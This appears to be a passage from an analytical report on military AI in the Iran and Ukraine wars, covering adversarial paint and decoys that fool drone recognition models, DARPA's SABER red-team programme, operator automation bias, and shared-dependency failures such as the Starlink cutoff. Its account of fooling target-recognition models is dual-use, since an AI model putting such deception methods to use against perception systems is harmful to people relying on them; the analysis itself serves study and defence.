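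*SABER*, DARPA's description of its own research programme, says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most demonstrations the researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings. The lack of an operational demonstration is weak evidence that the attacks would fail, because few people have tried them under realistic conditions and an army that succeeded would keep it secret.

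### Fooling a camera compared with jamming a radio

A jammer protects everything within its range, whichever model a drone uses, while paint protects only the vehicle it covers. A computed pattern may also work against only one family of models. To protect 1,000 lorries, an army has to paint every one, and repaint them when the other side updates its software. But paint needs no power and gives off no signal that an enemy could trace.

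Autonomy therefore seems to replace a weakness that an enemy can exploit over a whole area with weaknesses that it mostly has to exploit one vehicle at a time. This is a real gain for the side with the drones, but it would be much smaller if an enemy found a cheap pattern that worked against a widely used guidance module, since every drone with that module would share the weakness.

A jammed drone is usually just lost, but a deceived one may attack the wrong target. If it has no link to its operators, it can't send back video, so they may count a dummy launcher it hit as a real one destroyed.

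### Defences and their limits

In adversarial training, engineers train the model on pictures altered to mislead it. For each training picture, the computer searches for a pattern that fools the current model, as an attacker would, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as long. The model becomes harder to fool with the kinds of change the engineers thought of, but it often becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures.

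Testing models on varied pictures is a simpler measure that also helps. Ukraine's Avengers team, which builds recognition software for the defence ministry, tests its models on pictures kept out of the training set. According to CSIS, these show the same tank in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting. Such tests matter even when nobody is trying to deceive a model, because the cages and nets that crews add to stop explosives also change a vehicle's outline.

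Combining sensors can help expose decoys. A thermal camera shows whether an engine has run recently. CSIS reports that Skydio's X10D drone measures temperatures precisely enough for its operator to tell an active vehicle from an abandoned one. A laser scanner reveals an object's shape by measuring the distance to many points on it, so it would expose a flat picture of a launcher.

Suppose a decoy fools a drone's camera 60% of the time and its thermal sensor 30%. If the errors are independent and the drone attacks only when both sensors detect a target, the decoy succeeds 18% of the time. The same rule makes the drone miss more real targets. If each sensor recognises a real lorry 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time.

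The sensors' errors may not be independent, either. A dummy with a heater inside can fool both sensors, and a laser scanner would measure roughly the right shape on a plywood one. A real lorry parked all night with its engine off looks cold. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine sensors among the field's overlooked problems. Weight and cost also limit what a small strike drone can carry, and a laser scanner emits light that an enemy may detect.

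**Checking over time.** A drone can require its model to give the same answer in, say, eight of ten successive frames. If the model were wrong in 30% of frames at random, it would make the same mistake in at least eight of ten only about 0.2% of the time. This works well against a flicker of light or a blurred frame, but much less well against a decoy, which looks like a launcher in every frame. Comparing views from different angles is more useful, because a pattern that fools the model from the front may not do so from the side. But Li and colleagues describe one attack on trackers that alters only a few frames and still makes the software lose its target for a long time.

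A drone could refuse to attack when its model is uncertain, and either hand the decision to a person or, if it has no link, fly home. This protects civilians, but it lets the enemy save a lorry by adding stripes that confuse the model. Models also cannot reliably detect when an image is unlike their training data, so the drone may still attack on a confident but wrong identification.

Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their AI models, partly in response to decoys and camouflage, according to CSIS. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", but in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) he says the model would need thousands of images of painted vehicles. If each sighting yields 50 usable images, collecting 5,000 would take 100 sightings. Developers can speed this up with computer-generated images. For comparison, the Ukrainian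 makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound, told CSIS they need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon.

The enemy can repaint a lorry in less than a week. Moore worried that programmers could spend far too much time on each new paint pattern for very little gain. Drones without a data link make this harder because they can't send back pictures of what fooled them.

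Marijan also warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may mistake a logo on a civilian vehicle for that pattern. Suppose a retrained model finds nine of the ten striped lorries on a road and wrongly flags one in 1,000 civilian vehicles. If 5,000 civilian vehicles use the road, the model makes nine correct reports and five false ones. The false reports are a nuisance if a person checks each one, but if a drone attacks without that check, more than a third of its targets are civilian.

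### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's earlier programme on this problem, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), developed defences and tools for testing them. Its successor, SABER, funds a red team that tries to defeat existing military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that improving the defences is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

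*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, describes two test machines. One is a self-driving ground vehicle for rough country, which the red team tries to slow down. Its sensors may include ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and a laser scanner. The other is a small helicopter-type drone with an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. The red team tries to foil its reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone is probably the easier target because it has fewer sensors to check against one another.

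The red team can combine physical patterns with hacking and electronic attack, but the attack must affect the AI, so simply jamming the drone's link doesn't count. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings, which an enemy can also manipulate. The team's access to information will range from full access to the model to none, which should show how much an enemy gains by capturing the model.

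The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on the ground vehicle and nine on the drone, then writes up its methods. Each nine-month stage has four experiments of at least a week, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

score = 1 ÷ (*a* × performance + *b* × time + *c* × cost)

Performance is how well the machine does under attack as a share of how well it does normally. Time and cost measure what the attack required, on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. The first experiment sets a baseline, which the team is supposed to beat by 20% in the third experiment and 40% in the fourth.

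The score combines the attack's effect on performance with its time and cost, so it doesn't directly measure how vulnerable the vehicle is. Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 20 to 12 km/h, a performance of 0.6. With time and cost both at 0.5 and equal weights, the score is about 1.9. If the team prepares the same attack faster and cuts the time to 0.2, the score rises by 23%, although the vehicle drives no slower. Judging whether the AI can be fooled therefore requires the performance figures themselves.

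DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for the programme and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began around then, the drone experiments would start in mid-2027 and the programme would end in spring 2028. Much of the work is secret and DARPA must approve any publication, so the public may see only a summary.

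### A field test that could settle the question

A convincing test would send drones with current software against real vehicles outdoors, at different distances, in different weather and with working engines. It would need several versions of the same vehicle:

| Vehicle | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Standard green lorry | The normal success rate |
| Lorry with random blotches in the same colours as the computed patterns | Whether any unfamiliar paint works as well as a calculation |
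| Lorry with dazzle stripes | Whether the Russian paint works |
| Lorry with a pattern computed from the drone's own model | The most an enemy could achieve after capturing a drone |
| Lorry with a pattern computed from a similar open model | Whether attacks transfer |
| Heated dummy lorry | Whether the drone attacks decoys |

Skilled pilots with a clear video link would fly against the same vehicles, to show whether autonomy adds a weakness or has one that human pilots share. The drones could pull up just before impact, so each could fly many times.

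If drones normally succeed 75% of the time, about 55 flights against each vehicle would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. This would require around 330 flights for the software and another 330 for the pilots. Detecting a fall to 65% would take about six times as many flights. The developers should then get a week to retrain their models before a second round, because a pattern that works for only a few days is a much smaller threat than one that still works after an update.

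The results would also help armed forces decide where to spend money. If only the pattern computed from the drone's own model worked, they should concentrate on preventing the enemy from obtaining their models. If random blotches worked just as well, secrecy would help little, and they should instead buy more varied training images and a second sensor.

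## Do trained operators notice when the AI is wrong?

A model that mistakes a dummy launcher for a real one does no harm if the person reviewing its recommendation rejects it. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decision relies on the officer at the screen to catch such errors. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September said people under time pressure approve what they see. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems used in Iran largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

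Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a dummy launcher because the software labelled it as real, and an error of omission by overlooking a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement. A force can cure one failing by causing the other, since an officer who rejects all the software's advice never approves a strike on a decoy.

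### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired.

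The British board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, traced the error to several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the wider air traffic. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

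A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and damaged it with a missile. On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes a crew that saw what looked like a ballistic missile but was probably a false track caused by interference between radars. The crew was told only to ready the launchers, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

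The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the enemy launched nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have shown about ten false missiles and nine real ones.

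*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by the habit of defaulting to automatic settings. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, also blamed training built on routine drills, which gave crews little practice in judging doubtful tracks.

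Automation bias only partly explains the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no second source to contradict either, so they had little conflicting evidence to ignore. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but they would have risked their lives if the missile had been real.

### How the Navy ran Aegis

The US Navy's ship-defence system, Aegis, can also fire without a person's approval. By Scharre's account, it differed from Patriot less in its technology than in how crews used it. A ship's officers decide beforehand which kinds of track the computer may engage and how much it may do alone, and they test these rules. They normally keep a person in charge of each launch and save the fully automatic setting for attacks too fast for human reactions. The crew also has a switch that blocks every launch. Such a switch would probably have prevented the loss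 of the F/A-18, because the Patriot crew seem not to have realised that readying the system would make it fire.

An Aegis crew made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the answer. The Navy's inquiry suggests a somewhat more complicated explanation. The ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending military one. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays.

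The Navy's method looks safer, but these accidents are too few to prove it. Patriot crews also had far more friendly aircraft overhead than ship crews usually do, and nobody seems to have given both kinds of crew the same test.

### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The researchers made the advice right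 or wrong at random.

A moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI seems to make people most likely to follow an algorithm. People with that amount had a 25% chance of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

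That isn't the same as trusting the AI too much. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, barely better than chance, and such a person is sensible to follow an algorithm that has passed extensive tests. The figures also count good and bad changes together. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the experiment gives little information about real experts.

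In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured how often people were misled in the easier rounds, where people could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. About half the advice was wrong, so when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it roughly 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The paper's statistical model gives almost the same figures.

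The cadets also paid more attention to reliability. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate either way.

Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, anyone who was right from the start and kept the answer counts as having rejected good advice. The paper describes the analysis as limited to contradictory advice, but it contains 516 rounds, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which an algorithm should have advised (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

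The result on wrong advice is more reliable, but it may not carry over to a headquarters. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. They also got 77% correct in practice, against 52% for the civilians, though the statistical model adjusts for this. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. Most importantly, half the advice was wrong, whereas a working system is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

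Some current models make errors that an operator would need to catch. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes simulated trials run by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. In 69–72% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly treated a primary school in Iran as a military target. No human reviewer took part, and the trials concerned one kind of site, so this isn't the model's average error rate.

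### How many errors get past an operator

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong. An operator catches half of the 50 errors but also rejects 5% of the 950 correct recommendations. The operator therefore approves 25 wrong recommendations and rejects about 48 correct ones. Errors make up 2.7% of the approved recommendations, down from 5% before review.

If deception raises the error rate to 30% and the operator is just as careful as before, 150 errors get through, and nearly one in five approved recommendations is wrong.

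| Situation | Errors that pass | Good recommendations lost | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, operator catches half | 25 | 48 | 3% |
| 30% wrong, operator catches half | 150 | 35 | 18% |
| 30% wrong, decoys are convincing and operator catches a fifth | 240 | 35 | 27% |
| 30% wrong, suspicious operator catches 90% but rejects 15% of good ones | 30 | 105 | 5% |

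The third row may be the most realistic for a good decoy, because whatever fools the camera may also fool a person looking at the same picture. The operator would have to catch 92% of the errors to bring the number that get through back down to 25.

A headquarters that counted the operator's rejections could notice that something had changed before it knew what. Rejections rise from about 73 in the normal case to 185 under deception, even though the operator is no more careful. But with the convincing decoys they rise only to 95, which a busy staff might attribute to chance or bad weather.

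### Human checks in the war with Iran

There is little public evidence of how carefully people checked AI-assisted targets in Iran. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. Most of the detail concerns the school in Minab and comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to reporters.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what such officials told Bloomberg. Satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. Staff still entered the outdated record of a military site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records, though it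 isn't clear why. If this is right, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Three of CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software. Staff who wait for a warning that never comes need better software or training, but those who ignore warnings need more time or different orders.

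People had information that could have saved the school. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had the same outdated information and no comparison of old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt the target. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start" of checking a target.

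Central Command also had fewer people to do this checking, because its team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. No such team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. One person checking 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, and ten people would have about seven minutes. But planners can check an opening target list in the weeks before a war, so haste on the day can't be the whole explanation.

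Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but that person could have made it without checking anything. A UN fact-finding mission, which counted 157 dead, found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to hold back its own findings until after the November elections, and by late October it had not announced a release date. No published official finding attributes the strike to AI, and none of these accounts mentions enemy deception.

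In another case during the war, people did catch the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Torpey writes that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which made up the claim. The report circulated across the armed forces, which began planning to intercept the ship. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake shortly before the operation. Several people had presumably read the report by then without noticing the error, so the case is better evidence for the value of many checks than for the alertness of any one reader.

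### What helps an operator notice

If two reviewers each catch half of 50 errors and work from different information, only about 12 errors get past both. If both use the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same errors, and up to 25 may get through. A second reviewer at Minab would have helped only by checking a different source, such as a current map.

The same applies when the second reviewer is a machine. Since the strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a sensible use of AI because software can compare thousands of records with recent images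 without tiring. But it may also make staff more likely to assume a target is safe to strike if the software hasn't flagged it.

A display can help by showing how uncertain a recommendation is. For an old building, the most useful information may be the date someone last confirmed its use. A model's confidence score helps only if it matches the results, so that about nine in ten targets scored at 90% turn out to be real. A good decoy makes the score misleading because the model is confident but wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the best designs prompt people to verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

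Operators also need time to review targets, and a commander can decide which targets get more of it. With 50 hours to review 1,000 targets, reviewers have three minutes for each. If 100 of the targets are near civilian buildings, reviewers could instead spend 21 minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest. The sorting has to use a source other than the target database, or a school that the database lists as a barracks will get only one minute.

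Because real errors are rare, operators can practise with planted ones. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 50 a day, an error comes up about once in 20 working days, and the operator may stop looking. An instructor who adds one false recommendation a day gives the operator a reason to keep checking and can measure how many are caught. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for teams of ground robots, an AI model and a human analyst. The command centre mixes "bait tasks" with real work, such as showing the analyst an image whose contents it already knows, to find out whether an enemy has compromised a member of the team. In their computer simulation, missions succeeded about 80% of the time under heavy attack, eight times the baseline rate. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show how real analysts would react. On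 a live network, software would have to remove all planted targets before they could reach a weapon.

Finally, operators can base their trust on the system's track record. Daniels wants military education to produce "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt", and the cadets' response to the adviser's testing suggests that people can learn this. A record has to be fairly long to be useful, because a model that has made five errors in 100 checked cases could plausibly have a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 11%. The record also loses much of its value after the model is updated or when the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy.

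### A measurement that would settle the dispute

The existing experiments used members of the public and cadets, and the wartime accounts describe only a few cases that became news. A better test would have serving targeting staff work a full shift at their usual screens and at a wartime pace. At first, 5% of the AI's recommendations would be wrong because of ordinary faults. Then, without warning, decoys and forged records would raise this to 30%. Some groups would have more time, and some would have a source of information independent of the AI. Others would do the same work without AI, because people also make mistakes on their own.

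The test would have to report the share of errors that operators caught and the share of good recommendations they rejected. It should also record how long each group took to suspect deception. The Army would need roughly 385 errors to measure the share caught to within about five percentage points. At an error rate of 5%, that means 7,700 recommendations, or about 190 for each of 40 operators, and rather more if the operators differ greatly in skill. If operators still caught more than nine-tenths of the errors under deception without rejecting many good recommendations, commanders could reasonably treat them as a last defence. If they caught half or fewer, the force would have to stop most of the bad recommendations caused by deception before operators saw them.

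The Pentagon could also learn a good deal from the war with Iran by having a new team recheck a random 500 of the 13,000 targets, using sources the first reviewers did not have. If Maven's records show how long each reviewer spent on a target and how often they rejected one, the team could compare the hurried approvals with the careful ones.

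## Do backup systems fail together?

Backup systems can fail together when they depend on the same thing. A brigade with four radios from four manufacturers can still lose them all if each connects through the same satellite company. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Similarly, two reviewers who check targets against the same outdated database tend to miss the same errors.

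### How a shared weakness changes the odds

Suppose a brigade has four channels, as in a PACE plan, and each fails 30% of the time in battle. If the failures are independent, all four fail together 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. Now add a 10% chance of one event that disables all four. The channels still fail separately in the other 90% of cases, so:

chance of total failure = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 10.7%

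Almost all of this comes from the shared event. Adding more copies reduces only the remainder, which is already small. Adding a channel that the event can't affect reduces the shared event's contribution.

| Arrangement | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Four channels with no shared weakness | 0.8% |
| Four channels that one event can disable | 10.7% |
| Eight channels that one event can disable | 10.0% |
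| Three such channels and one that the event can't affect | 3.7% |

Replacing one channel with a different design therefore helps much more than doubling the number of channels, even if the replacement is no more reliable. In this example, the replacement also fails 30% of the time.

Testing the channels one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Each would fail 37% of the time, counting the shared event, so a planner who assumed independence would calculate a 1.9% chance of losing all four. The true chance is more than five times as high. In war, the planner also can't treat the 10% chance of the shared event as fixed, because an enemy who learns what the channels share has a good reason to attack it.

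### Russia's loss of Starlink

Starlink was never officially sold in Russia, but Russian units in Ukraine got terminals through grey-market dealers. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that almost all their front-line coordination came to rely on them. Crews also fitted terminals to drones. The Molniya drone normally flies about 30 km, but with Starlink it helped Russia attack traffic up to 100 km behind the front in January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

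On 1 February, SpaceX began restricting Starlink at Ukraine's request, and within days only terminals on an approved Ukrainian list worked. This one company's decision cut Russian infantry units off from their neighbours and drone crews off from live video. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how, on 10 February, Russia's own internet censor then began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that many units used to send coordinates and warn of drones. Any unit that reached Telegram through Starlink had never had two separate channels.

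Ukrainian forces retook 201 km² between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press. *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems* (Sedlák, 2026) describes advances of 10 to 12 km in the south, where Russian commanders were working from maps that exaggerated their own gains. Sedlák thinks communications failures contributed significantly. They can't be the whole explanation, because the first reports of new Ukrainian offensives came shortly before the Starlink cutoff. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) adds that the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState marked the ground as contested rather than liberated.

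Russian command didn't collapse, because some of its older channels didn't depend on Starlink. Kolomychenko lists radio networks and fibre-optic cables laid behind the front. According to an analyst quoted by Kitachayev, headquarters that could use cables suffered least, while mobile infantry and drone teams suffered most.

The substitutes were much worse at carrying drone video. CEPA, a think tank, describes chains of modems and relay stations about 2 km apart. A chain works only if every relay does, so if each works 95% of the time, a 20 km chain of ten relays works about 60% of the time. Some units put large antennas on tall buildings, where Ukrainian forces could see them from many kilometres away. A Ukrainian spokesman reported fewer FPV drone strikes near Zaporizhzhia but more glide bombs, which don't need Starlink.

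The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least six months to recreate some of what its Starlink drones had achieved. By May, Sedlák was citing reports that Russian-made satellite terminals were arriving in large quantities, though he thought they might take years to match Starlink's efficiency.

### Ukraine's dependence on the same satellites

Starlink resists jamming well, which is why Ukraine uses it to guide many of its longer-range drones. But a force that relies on it to avoid jamming becomes more dependent on SpaceX and the US government. Ukraine's military drones use Starshield, a more secure version for government customers. Starshield runs on the same satellites as Starlink, so an ordinary Starlink terminal is a poor backup for it.

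On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connections when they flew fast. Nobody had warned Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). One corps reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds at 110–120 km/h, long enough for a drone to travel roughly 300 to 670 metres. The corps cancelled some missions.

The February measures against Russia may have made this kind of failure possible. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that terminals in Ukraine now lose their connection at an average speed of just over 70 km/h unless they have a special military account. At least three Ukrainian units reported regular dropouts at 75 km/h, as would happen if their accounts had lost the exemption. A specialist quoted in the article also considered a software fault possible.

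*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted officials who said the White House gave the order while pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. SpaceX later blamed a technical issue, but *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on 2 December that the cause had still not been established. Ukrainian crews couldn't fix the problem, whatever its cause.

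On 24 October, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced stable Starlink/Starshield connections at speeds above 400 km/h (*Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed*, 2026). By 12 November, a 161 km/h limit was back, according to Reuters (*Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). Military sources told Myronyshena that the limit applied only over occupied land, where it had caused heavy losses of strike drones and forced units to cancel missions (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, 2026).

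The limit also weakened air defence. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that, according to President Zelensky, interceptor drones lost contact above 100 mph (161 km/h) and so couldn't catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Units with seemingly unrelated jobs had the same weakness. These accounts come mainly from Ukrainians who wanted the limit lifted, and they don't include loss rates. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps said in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly.

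Starlink doesn't work inside Russia, so the drones Ukraine uses to attack refineries there communicate by other means. Cook reports that Ukraine resumed these attacks on 15 October, a day after the first restrictions. Because Ukraine had spent years having to operate without Starlink over Russia, it had one strike force that the limit couldn't stop.

### Data centres and network nodes in the Gulf

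An enemy can also destroy shared equipment. Besides the satellite terminals in Bahrain, Iran targeted missile-defence radars in the United Arab Emirates and Jordan and reportedly damaged an American E-3 radar aircraft in Saudi Arabia. The Space Review cites an estimate of $800 million in damage during the first two weeks of the war. It describes the effect on air-defence and satellite communication equipment as critical, but the effect on the whole US network as unclear.

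American forces still struck thousands of targets in the first weeks of the war, so the damage evidently didn't stop the targeting system. The backups could have worked, or the damage could have missed the parts Maven depended on. Telling which is right would require records of which services failed and where the work moved.

Less is known publicly about the data centres. TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* calls data centres in the Middle East easy targets for cheap missiles and warns that a single hit can take entire systems offline. It gives no example of a military system that stopped working, but the danger is plausible. An army that keeps copies of its data in two buildings in the same city is protected against a fire in one of them, but one volley of missiles could destroy both.

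Palantir has begun supplying shipping containers filled with Nvidia hardware, which armies can place near the front. This spreads the computers over more locations but leaves armies dependent on the same software company and chipmaker.

Andreas Hellander's company, Scaleout, sells software that keeps AI models running on local computers when a link fails. In the same article, he acknowledges that targeting from a partial or outdated picture is risky.

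### One data layer and one model

Local copies, like those on NGC2's vehicles, don't protect a unit from a fault in the software itself. Teams led by Anduril and Lockheed Martin each developed a version of NGC2 with a different division. In June 2026 the Army chose a common data layer for both versions, combining software from Anduril, Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) says that each division will still have its own mix of applications and network equipment. A fault in one division's radios should therefore not spread to the other, but a bad update to the data layer could reach both divisions and their vehicles.

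A headquarters that planned to use Maven, another Palantir product, as a backup for NGC2 would need to check which software, accounts and cloud services the two share.

A recognition model used by many units creates a similar risk. Suppose 100 units share one model, and each month an enemy has a 5% chance of finding camouflage that defeats it. An average of five units are affected per month, but in any given month it is either none or all 100. If the units instead use five unrelated models, with 20 units on each, the average is still five. The enemy now has a 23% chance each month of defeating at least one model, but almost no chance of defeating all five. Using different models makes small failures more common but total failure much rarer, which is usually better for an army that can send help from one unit to another.

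In practice, AI models are usually related, because developers often start from the same open-source model. Buying from five companies therefore doesn't guarantee five independent chances of success.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that backups can sometimes differ even when they run on a common platform. Palantir said that Maven switched to other language models without any operational effect. If that is true, it helped that the platform could accept a different model and that staff had months to make the change, whereas SpaceX's customers in Ukraine had no notice.

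### One chip on both sides

Nvidia's Jetson computers are the most widely used for running AI on drones and similar machines, according to GovAI, and developers in China and Russia use them too. Makers of competing products claim lower prices, better efficiency or more computing power, so armed forces have alternatives.

A serious flaw in the chip or its basic software could make drones on both sides vulnerable. A government that knew of the flaw could ask Nvidia to publish a fix, which would protect its own drones but might also protect the enemy's. Keeping the flaw secret would leave its own drones exposed.

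The danger is probably smaller for a drone in flight than for a computer on a network. An attacker has to reach the chip to exploit a flaw, and a drone without a radio has few ways in besides its camera. Attackers have a better opportunity before the flight, when crews install updates. A chip shortage would also take time to matter, since it would halt production of new drones but wouldn't ground those already built. No one seems to have reported a flaw in Jetson chips disabling a large number of military drones.

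### The case for standard systems

Standard equipment is usually cheaper, and soldiers who move between units don't have to learn it again. It can also be safer. Hellander lists updating software safely across a mixed fleet as one of the hardest problems in this work, and says a central system provides a clear place to enforce security and approve models. If one security team needs ten weeks to repair a data layer, it would need 40 weeks to repair four equally flawed ones.

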